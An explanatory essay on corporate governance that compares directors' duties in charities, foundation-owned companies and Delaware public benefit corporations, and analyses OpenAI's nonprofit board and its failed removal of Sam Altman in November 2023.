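| Britain | The company's success for its shareholders, having regard to others | Shareholders, by simple majority | The company, or a shareholder with a judge's permission | Shareholders and the public, including a yearly section 172 statement |
| Germany | The interest of the enterprise, which the statute doesn't define | Shareholders and employees choose the supervisory board, which appoints the managers | The company, or, with a court's permission, shareholders with 1% of the capital or €100,000 in nominal value | The supervisory board, including its employee members, as well as shareholders and the public |
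| France | The company's own interest, considering social and environmental issues | Shareholders, by simple majority, except for one or more employee directors | The company or any shareholder; outsiders can challenge only the *société à mission* title | Shareholders and the public; a mission committee if there is one |
| India | The company, its shareholders, employees and community, and the environment | Shareholders, by simple majority | The company, or large enough groups of shareholders or depositors | Shareholders and the public |
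| Canada | The corporation, treating stakeholders fairly | Shareholders, by simple majority | The company, a shareholder with a judge's permission, or creditors and others through the oppression remedy | Shareholders and, if the company is listed, the public |

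## Charities and foundations: boards with no owners

Shareholders choose at least some of the directors of large companies in all five countries, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. It can charge for its services and make a profit, as many hospitals and universities do, but the people who control it may not share the profit among themselves. Henry Hansmann, who later defended shareholder primacy with Kraakman, called this rule the nondistribution constraint in 1980. Managers can still draw a reasonable salary.

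Hansmann thought nonprofits exist because customers sometimes cannot judge what they are buying. Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, give the example of a patient in an emergency, who has no time to compare hospitals and may have more trust in one where nobody gets richer by skimping on her care. But managers who cannot keep the savings have less reason to cut waste.

### The duty to a purpose

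A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose the law regards as good for the public, such as relieving poverty or curing disease. Its directors owe duties of care and loyalty, much as company directors do. Many American lawyers add a duty of obedience, which requires directors to keep the charity to the purpose in its founding documents.

In 1999 the board of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital wanted to sell its valuable buildings and spend the money on clinics in poorer neighbourhoods. A New York judge refused to approve the sale, citing the duty of obedience. The board had decided to sell before it reconsidered the hospital's mission.

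Other lawyers deny that obedience is a separate duty. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, treats it as part of loyalty, since a charity's directors must be loyal to its purpose. Whether obedience is a separate duty could affect how closely a judge examines a decision. Judges usually defer to directors on how to run a hospital, but may decide for themselves whether opening clinics counts as running one.

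Strict obedience could also stop charities from adapting. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes to fight polio. After a vaccine brought polio under control, its directors turned to birth defects.

### Who can make the board keep to its purpose

In many charities the directors choose their own successors, so nobody outside the board can vote them out. Some charities have members who elect the board, and a few let an outside body appoint it.

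The public benefits from a charity but usually cannot sue its directors, because charities might otherwise spend donations defending themselves against people with grudges. Instead, the state's attorney general sues on the public's behalf. This role comes from English common law, according to Kunstler-Goldman and Johns, two lawyers who supervised charities for New York and California. Attorneys general can investigate a charity and ask a court to make directors repay misused money, to reform the charity's governance or to appoint new directors, according to *Toward the Ideal of Uniformity, Transparency and Efficiency in State Regulation* (Gano and Emerson, 2025). They can also negotiate conditions before a charity makes a major change, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did with OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

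A few other people can sue, though the rules vary by state. California lets a single director sue the others. Donors traditionally cannot sue over a gift once they have made it, unless they reserved that right in writing. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled that a foundation that had paid for scholarships at the University of Bridgeport could not sue after the university closed its nursing school. Many states now let someone who sets up a charitable trust sue to enforce it. In 2001 a New York court also let a donor's widow sue a hospital over his gift for treating alcoholism.

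Beneficiaries can sue if they have what judges call a special interest, which usually means belonging to a small and clearly defined group. A charity that serves the whole public has no such group. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), elderly women who qualified for a place in a Washington home for poor widows could challenge the trustees' plan to sell it.

Most charities must file a yearly return with the federal tax authority, and anyone can read it. Forty-two states also require charities to register. New York officials used the federal returns to find charities that had lent money to their own officers or directors, which is illegal in that state, and nearly all of them corrected the violation after receiving a letter.

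But few officials have time to look. Gano and Emerson, both retired state charity officials, report that most states have fewer than three full-time staff overseeing charities, and a third have less than one. A 2016 survey counted about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 states and territories, or roughly one for every 4,000 of the country's 1.4 million or so charities. Officials acted against fundraising abuses more often than any other kind of problem, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many States Don't Have a Full-Time Charity Regulator, Report Says* (2016). A former regulator told Nonprofit Quarterly that officials rely heavily on tips from staff, board members, donors and journalists.

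An attorney general may also have other priorities. A charitable trust that supports a school for poor children controls the Hershey chocolate company. When the trustees tried to sell the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to stop them by arguing that a sale could hurt the town of Hershey. The children would probably have gained from a high price, but the town's voters wanted to keep the factories.

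### Companies owned by foundations

Berle feared that directors who did not answer to shareholders would answer to no one and take the money for themselves. The nondistribution constraint forbids charity directors to take the money, but they could still be lazy or careless. Foundations that control ordinary companies are a good test of that risk, because their directors gain nothing from higher profits and no raider can buy out the foundation.

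Such foundations are most important in Denmark. Their companies make up more than half the value of the Danish stock market and employ about 6% of the country's workers, according to *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* ("What does the research show about the Danish foundation model as a form of ownership?"), a review by Steen Thomsen (2026). Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, wrote it for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary and co-wrote many of the studies it covers.

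Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, describe how a foundation usually comes to control a company. The founder irrevocably gives it a controlling stake and writes the foundation's charter, which typically puts the company's success first and charity second. The foundation's directors mostly choose their own successors and earn a fixed fee, about $13,000 a year on average. A regulator can replace them for gross violations of the law but not for bad management, and private parties generally cannot sue them.

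The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. At Bosch, the German engineering company, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the capital but has no votes, and a separate trust partnership holds most of the votes.

Foundation-owned companies do about as well as others. Hansmann and Thomsen report that between 1982 and 2008 their average return on equity was similar to that of other Danish companies, and their earnings varied less from year to year. They give three reasons for caution:

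- Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the other companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and the comparison.
- Foundations are short of capital, so they may invest only in their best projects. That raises the average return but can mean less profit overall.
- Small foundation-owned companies tend to be less profitable than their rivals, and large ones more so.

The two authors also studied 110 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008 and scored each on how separate its foundation was from the company. A company scored higher if, for example, the two boards shared no more than two members, the foundation had its own office, or some of the company's shares traded publicly. Companies with higher scores were more profitable. Directors of a more separate foundation may find it easier to judge the company's managers, or may think of themselves more as owners,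 but the authors could not tell which from the data.

### Survival and long-term investment

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012.

| | Foundation-owned | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Share of 30-year-old companies gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
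| Shareholders' money as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The study found a very large difference in survival, but it counted some companies as gone because another company had bought them. Foundations seldom sell their companies, so those companies would last longer on this measure even if they were no better run. Foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely to disappear in a given year than family-owned ones.

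The evidence on long-term investment is weaker than the evidence on cautious finance. Foundation-owned companies borrow less, but among companies with at least 100 employees, they scored lower than others on the part of the index that covers investment, including research. Thomsen notes that foundation-owned companies do more than 30% of Danish business research while producing about 12% of the economy's value added, though drug research at Novo Nordisk probably explains much of that. He also cites a study of Germany, Austria and Switzerland in which foundation-owned companies' sales grew more slowly than those of other companies.

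Managers of foundation-owned companies do seem to answer to someone. They were less likely to leave than managers elsewhere, but their departures rose more after a loss-making year, by about 11 per hundred companies compared with three elsewhere. This difference was not significant among large companies.

Selection could explain part of the good results. Founders are unlikely to set up a foundation to own a failing company, and many set one up only when they are old, by which time weaker companies have closed. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that this matters much, because half of the companies they studied had belonged to a foundation for more than 50 years, long enough for an early advantage to fade. But a famous brand may keep a company profitable for a century, and founders with such brands may be more likely to choose a foundation. Thomsen now thinks that selection probably plays a role.

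Danish savings banks are a rare case in which founders did not choose foundation ownership. A 1988 law let these cooperatives become listed companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring. The sample is small, and the banks had long been mediocre before they converted. Still, their record suggests that foundation ownership alone does not make a company well run or careful.

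### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

A foundation can be a forceful owner. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its chair, vice chair and five independent directors would leave the board. They had wanted to add a few new skills but otherwise preserve continuity, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted bigger changes, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors*. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, already chaired the foundation (Deccan Herald, *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup*). The four employee-elected directors stayed.

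Novo Nordisk's directors therefore answered to the foundation, much as other directors answer to a controlling shareholder. But if the foundation's directors were wrong about the company, nobody outside the foundation could remove them for it. Having the same person chair both boards also makes it harder for the foundation to judge the company independently.

### A foundation that owns the dangerous product

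How a foundation would handle our example depends on why it owns the company. Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), distinguish nonprofits that own a company for its income from those that own it to control how it behaves. They class Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Ikea as owned for income, and OpenAI before October 2025 as owned for control.

Suppose a foundation owns the whole company and spends the dividends on cancer research. Releasing the product now would leave the foundation $1.5bn better off on average. Its purpose covers cancer patients but not the disaster's victims, so directors who considered only that purpose would release the product, even though none of them would profit personally.

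A foundation that puts the company's survival first might delay the release. If the company is worth $50bn, delay costs 4% of its value for certain, while release brings a 1% chance of losing all of it. The foundation would delay only if it thought that losing the company was at least four times as bad as losing $50bn. Foundation-owned companies have low debts, which suggests that their owners will pay something for safety, but not that they would pay this much. Such a foundation would also worry only about disasters that could destroy the company. If a law capped the company's liability at $5bn, survival would no longer be a reason to delay, though the victims would be worse off.

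Some evidence suggests that foundation-owned companies treat outsiders better. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that in 28 countries they scored about eight percentage points higher than other companies on ratings of environmental, social and governance conduct. These ratings mostly reflect policies and everyday conduct, so they are a poor guide to how a board would treat a 1% chance of disaster. Foundation ownership also does not guarantee good conduct. Foundation-owned Bosch supplied engine control units that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, and in 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90m for failing to supervise its staff properly.

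Now suppose the foundation's purpose is to make sure that this kind of product is safe for everyone. Its directors would then have to count strangers' losses, and would have a duty to use their control of the company to delay the release. If they allowed it anyway, millions of people might die in an accident. Unlike a few dozen widows defending their home, the people at risk would be far too large and vague a group to have a special interest, so they probably could not sue and would have to rely on the attorney general.

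A state attorney general would need to hear about the engineers' estimate before the launch, and it would not appear in the charity's yearly return. He might also care less about victims who lived in other states or countries. Hwang and Lund argue that a sincere purpose can replace shareholders' supervision, partly because it gives staff and others a standard to enforce. In this case the people at risk would probably depend on an engineer who had read the estimate and was willing to call the attorney general's office.

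## Public benefit corporations: the duty to balance

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that sells shares like any other and also commits itself to a stated public benefit. A charity can put a public purpose first, but it cannot sell shares, which makes it hard to raise large sums from investors. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs.

### What the Delaware statute requires

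Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, the certificate of incorporation must identify the company as a public benefit corporation (PBC) and name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on someone or something other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. It can be medical, educational, environmental, artistic or almost anything similar, and the statute sets no minimum size.

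Section 365 requires directors to balance three interests: the shareholders' money, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit stated in the company's certificate. The directors of a PBC that teaches children to read must also consider the people who live next to its printing works. In our example, the strangers at risk would probably count as people the company affects, whatever benefit its certificate named.

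The same section protects directors who balance the three interests badly. A director satisfies his duties to the company and its shareholders if his decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict of interest. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. The usual exemption from damages can therefore cover him, so a director who neglects the public will seldom have to pay any.

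Directors have no duty to people merely because the stated public benefit would help them or the company's conduct affects them. The directors must weigh the interests of the strangers in our example, but the strangers cannot sue them for weighing those interests badly.

Under section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, $2m of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. For a company worth $50bn, the plaintiffs would need $2m of shares (0.004%) if it is listed and $1bn if it is not.

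The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Many other states require a yearly public report and an outside evaluation, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020). Delaware lets a company adopt stricter reporting rules in its certificate or bylaws but does not require them. The shareholders in our example might not get a report until two years after the launch, and the strangers might never see one.

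Section 368 leaves the law for other companies unchanged, so an ordinary company's directors cannot cite the public benefit corporation statute to justify putting other people's interests ahead of shareholders' interests.

It used to be harder to become a PBC or to stop being one. In 2015 legislators lowered the vote needed to become one to two thirds of the shares, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In July 2020 they replaced the two-thirds rule with a simple majority in both cases (Potter Anderson, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). They also abolished the right of shareholders who opposed the move to have a court set a fair price for their shares. These changes made PBCs more popular but weakened their commitment to a public benefit. Before 2020, an investor who owned 34% of a PBC could stop it from abandoning its mission, but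 now that would take half of the votes.

### Permission, balance and priority

The phrase "must consider the public" is often applied to any company with a social mission, and it can mean several things. Constituency statutes like Pennsylvania's allow directors to consider people other than shareholders. The PBC statute requires them to, but does not set how much weight those people's interests get. A charity's directors must put its purpose first, and a company can adopt a similar rule for some decisions, as OpenAI has for safety.

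| | Permission | Duty to balance | Duty to put the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the board consider the strangers? | No | Yes | Yes, ahead of profit |
| Can it release the product now? | Yes | Yes, if it has weighed their losses | No, unless release is better for the public |
| Can it delay? | Yes | Yes | It must, unless release is better for the public |

A board that gives strangers' losses more than a third of the weight it gives shareholders' losses will delay, and one that gives them less will release. The statute accepts either decision. A board that gave strangers' losses no weight would breach its duty, but if it had read and discussed the engineers' estimate, an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether it had given them no weight or a fifth of the weight of shareholders' losses.

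The stated benefit might not settle whether to release the product either. It is a reason to delay if the certificate commits the company to making this kind of technology safe, but it may be a reason to release if the certificate commits the company to getting the product to people who need it.

A duty to put the public first is much stricter, and sometimes too strict. Suppose the delay cost $20bn instead of $2bn. Release, with an expected cost of $5bn, would be better for everyone as a whole, but a board that considered the public's losses before anything else would still have to delay. In practice it would probably find some flexibility, because customers are members of the public too, and a company that has lost $20bn may be unable to do much for its mission.

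### The first ruling

No Delaware court ruled on PBC directors' duties until July 2026, when Nathan Cook, a judge on the Court of Chancery, decided *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). The case was about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students. The terms of MPower's own borrowing required it to hold at least $17m in cash by 31 January 2025, and it was going to fall short.

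Two of MPower's lenders offered $20m in return for the right to turn almost $109m of its debt into shares, at a final price of $2.25 each. The company's last fundraising, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. The deal would raise the two lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%.

A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and bankers and gave other bidders nine days to make an offer. The committee approved the deal without a shareholder vote, although, according to the complaint, holders of more than half of the stock had objected and asked for one.

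Directors of an ordinary company would have had to seek the best price for shareholders, as Revlon's directors should have done. Cook ruled that PBC directors have no such duty, because considering only the price would conflict with their duty to balance. He left open whether judges should still review such deals more strictly than usual and ask whether the directors' balancing was reasonable.

The plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of MPower's shares, well above the 2% threshold, but lost before trial. They had conceded that the committee's members were disinterested and had not been grossly negligent. They complained that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook reasoned that this concerned only the shareholders' money, while a claim that PBC directors were badly informed has to address all three interests. When the plaintiffs later argued that the committee had balanced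 nothing, he replied that they had no facts to support this and could have asked to inspect the company's records. He also read the statute's phrase about sound judgment as a test for waste, where a company gets nothing at all for what it gives up.

On that reading, a PBC could release the dangerous product without failing the sound-judgment test, since the company would be $1.5bn better off on average. Shareholders who thought the board had ignored the strangers might have the plaintiffs' problem in reverse, because they would be complaining about only one or two of the three interests. A judge might be more sympathetic to them, since the statute exists to protect people other than shareholders.

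The ruling also changes directors' duties when the company is for sale. For example, a Delaware PBC's directors can accept $59bn from a buyer who will make the product safe over $60bn from one who will release it at once. National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms- PBC Directors Need Not Maximize Shareholder Value* advises boards to keep minutes showing that they considered all three interests, not just the price.

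### Whether the duty constrains anyone

Critics point out that only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance, and they have little reason to. If a shareholder with $2m of shares in our $50bn company sues and wins a delay, he pays his lawyers and, on average, makes his own shares worth $60,000 less. To sue, he would have to be unusually public-spirited and learn about the engineers' estimate before the launch.

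The record so far fits this argument. Before Cook's decision, Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reported that no Delaware PBC had ever been held liable for failing to pursue its mission, and that legal scholars could find no case in which anyone had tried to enforce a PBC's mission. MPower's shareholders did not try either, since they wanted a better price. The lack of cases probably means that hardly anyone has a reason to sue, though it could mean that PBCs keep their promises.

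The most worrying objection is still Berle's, that directors freed from their duty to shareholders would answer to no one. MPower's shareholders lost a protection they would have had in an ordinary company, and the students gained no right to sue.

Defenders reply that the form was meant to protect directors who want to do the right thing, and that it does this well. In an ordinary Delaware company, a director risks a suit by writing in the minutes that harm to strangers matters more than the shareholders' money. In a PBC, weighing that harm against the shareholders' money is part of the director's duty. If Craigslist had been a PBC, its founders could have said openly that they put public service ahead of some of the profit, although they might still have lost their case because their poison pill protected their own control. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery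 Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect significant protection for boards that are informed and disinterested and have a rational purpose.

The duty also affects what directors look at. To be informed, they need the material facts about the strangers' interests as well as the shareholders'. A PBC's lawyers would therefore want the board to see the engineers' estimate before it voted, and some directors who read it would vote differently.

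Defenders also argue that the form helps companies attract customers, employees and investors. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, notes that many customers and job applicants care about a company's ethics. The form may persuade them that a company means what it says. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, found that PBCs raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. Part of the reason seems to be that some investors want to do good. Venture capitalists put more into PBCs when they had raised funds with a social aim, and less after states adopted policies against investing on environmental or social grounds. But founders who choose the form may differ from others in ways that appeal to investors, so PBC status may explain only some of the gap. Raising more money also does not show that a company keeps its promise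 to benefit the public.

### What listed PBCs have done

Only one PBC listed its shares on a national exchange between 2013 and 2019, according to Morrison Foerster's *Capital Markets Embrace a Novel Corporate Form*. Dammann found nineteen that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that list only to buy another business. He compared each one's certificate with those of twenty ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for as long.

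Only four of the nineteen required more than a simple majority to give up PBC status or change the stated benefit. Thirteen of the other fifteen required a supermajority to change other parts of their certificates, so their lawyers were familiar with such provisions. Nine had a class of shares with extra votes, which can protect a mission by keeping the founders in control, but only while the founders believe in it.

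Dammann thinks inexperience explains some of this, because companies whose law firms had handled more PBC listings tended to have stronger commitments. He advises legislators to wait before tightening the rules. He may be right, but founders who are serious about a mission are also more likely to look for a law firm with PBC experience.

There is little evidence on how these companies behave. Their ratings for environmental, social and governance conduct did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary companies, though with only nineteen PBCs, a modest difference would be hard to detect. Sixteen had certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that licenses the "B Corporation" mark, either for themselves or for a subsidiary. Certification could be a sign of good conduct, but B Lab required Delaware companies that used its mark to adopt a benefit form, so some may have become PBCs to keep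 the mark.

### xAI leaves

When Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, he incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Nevada's rules were stricter than Delaware's in one respect. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year and to publish a report.

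In May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI, xAI quietly gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation. The change became public the following year, when CNBC reported on the company's state filings, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The yearly assessment and public report were supposed to let outsiders judge the company, but they were required only while it chose to remain a benefit corporation.

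Shareholders who disliked a Delaware PBC's decision to delay the dangerous product could elect directors who gave less weight to strangers' losses. The new board could then release the product and still comply with the statute, and the company would not have to give up its PBC status. Anthropic has tried to deal with this by giving a trust, rather than its investors, the power to elect most of its directors.

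## OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave investors even less say over its board. From 2015 to 2025 a charity controlled it. Investors could not vote for the charity's directors, who chose their own colleagues and successors.

### A duty to humanity

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk. Donors pledged $1bn.

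In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter explaining how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

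The sentence about humanity has less legal force than it seems to, because members of the public, like the beneficiaries of most charities, could not sue to enforce it.

By 2018 the board had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the GPT-3 model of 2020 needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, from 2018. The board therefore created what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1bn on a $10m investment. Staff received capped stakes too, and the nonprofit would own everything above the caps.

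The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors' paperwork began with a warning that the mission came before profit, that OpenAI might never make a profit, and that they would be wise to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI, and more than $13bn by 2024, without getting a seat on the board, according to Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the nonprofit's board could decide when OpenAI had built it, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

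### Who could hold the board to it

On paper, OpenAI's directors had a stricter duty than directors of a public benefit corporation have, because the business's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of profit. In our example, OpenAI's board would have had to delay the dangerous product unless releasing it was better for humanity.

The weakness was in the other three tests. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of Altman's removal, reported that a majority of the directors could add or remove a director, and concluded that the board was answerable only to itself.

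Apart from fellow directors, only the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI had incorporated, and California, where it operated, could sue. A former OpenAI employee and several lawyers argued in a letter for the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) that because the nonprofit fully controlled the business, the attorneys general's authority over the charity extended to the business. California's attorney general can also ask a court to dissolve a charity that fails to carry out its purposes, as the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out when it asked him to investigate OpenAI. But he did not have to act or let others act for him, and his office refused when Musk sought permission to sue on the state's behalf.

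The board had to disclose almost nothing to the public beyond the charity's annual tax return. OpenAI's 2022 return gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim noticed that the 2024 return, which became public only in November 2025, omitted both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. He sees this as a sign that profit now comes before safety. The change is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new wording closely follows the mission statement in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. But the delay in publication does show how late outsiders would learn of a real change.

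The directors were not well informed either. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who joined the board after the 2019 restructuring, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). A board in that position might never have seen the engineers' estimate in our example.

### Five days in November 2023

In March 2019 the nonprofit had eight directors. By November 2023 it had six, so four could outvote the other two, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the chairman. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he was waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman.

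The three independent directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. They asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo in a self-deleting email. In the memo he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

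On Friday 17 November the four directors removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement included no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as a director and offered to keep him on the staff, but he resigned within hours.

By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and newspapers reported that the board wanted him back. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that Toner supported it most strongly. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The idea was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 statement that it would merge with an organization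 that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Directors of an ordinary company could hardly say this, but a charity's directors could if they thought humanity would be better off without the company. Sutskever was sure that humanity would not have been better off without it at the time.

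According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), the board replaced Murati on Sunday with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the two men returned and the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

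Sutskever said he regretted his part in the board's actions and voted to bring Altman back. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not at first rejoin the board. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

### What came out later

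Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. It attributed his removal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety. Altman then rejoined the board. OpenAI also added independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

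More evidence emerged in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and others of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single act, had led to Altman's firing, according to Newsday. McCauley said the directors had little confidence that they knew enough to make informed decisions, Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported. Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

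Altman attributed the dispute to misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the court, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

One accusation resembles our example. Murati testified that Altman had not told the truth about whether a new model needed review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, which assessed risky releases. Sutskever's memo described a similar dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted in his deposition that he had known about it only second-hand and still did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping such a review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

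### Why the board lost

People have explained the board's defeat in three ways, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No group with power over the company was on the board's side | A careful board with good evidence would have lost too |
| The board handled the firing badly | The same directors could have won by preparing staff and Microsoft and giving their reasons |
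| The directors had not proved their charge | A proper investigation would have found too little to justify a firing, or enough to persuade the staff |

Sutskever's deposition strongly supports the second explanation. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. In his memo, he suggested people the directors might talk to, but he did not speak to several of the people it named and could not remember the board discussing it. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

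There is far more evidence on the third explanation now than when the staff signed their letter in 2023, because four people who had worked closely with Altman have since given similar accounts under oath. Much of that evidence still traces back to Murati, though, and three of the four had voted to fire Altman. The board needed proof of lying to persuade the employees, but not to dismiss him, because directors may legally dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust.

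But Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence, still wanted Altman back because she thought the company might otherwise fall apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the staff letter because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. More evidence against Altman would probably not have changed either woman's mind, which supports the first explanation.

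In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board, and the company's employees did not threaten to move to another company together. OpenAI's directors had at least as much legal control as the foundation, but OpenAI's employees could make that threat because Microsoft was ready to hire them and already supplied the computers they worked on.

The first explanation therefore seems to best explain why the board had to give in, while the second helps explain why it did so within five days. A better-prepared board might have won over Murati and kept some of the staff, but it would still have faced Microsoft's offer. However, the board was removing a popular leader, and employees might have put up with a decision to delay a product.

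### Amoral drift

Some scholars see the employees' reaction as a case of amoral drift, a company's gradual loss of its social commitments. Hart and Zingales attribute such drift partly to the threat of takeovers.

Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if it keeps a river clean and $110 if it pollutes. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $105. A small shareholder might give up $5 a share to save the river if the choice were his alone. But his few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so he feels little responsibility and sells. Enough others do the same for the bid to succeed. Directors who foresee this may start polluting first, to keep their jobs. Other directors may pollute without any bid because they believe the law requires them to maximize the share price.

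Nobody could make such a bid for OpenAI, since its investors did not elect the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that drift came instead from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company cannot easily replace. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can only vote or sell, but OpenAI's staff could walk out, and Microsoft could cut off the company's computing power.

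The employees had a lot of money at stake. While Altman was out, investors were withdrawing from deals to buy employees' shares and considering writing the company's value down to zero. In early 2024, after he returned, employees sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80bn, up from $29bn the year before.

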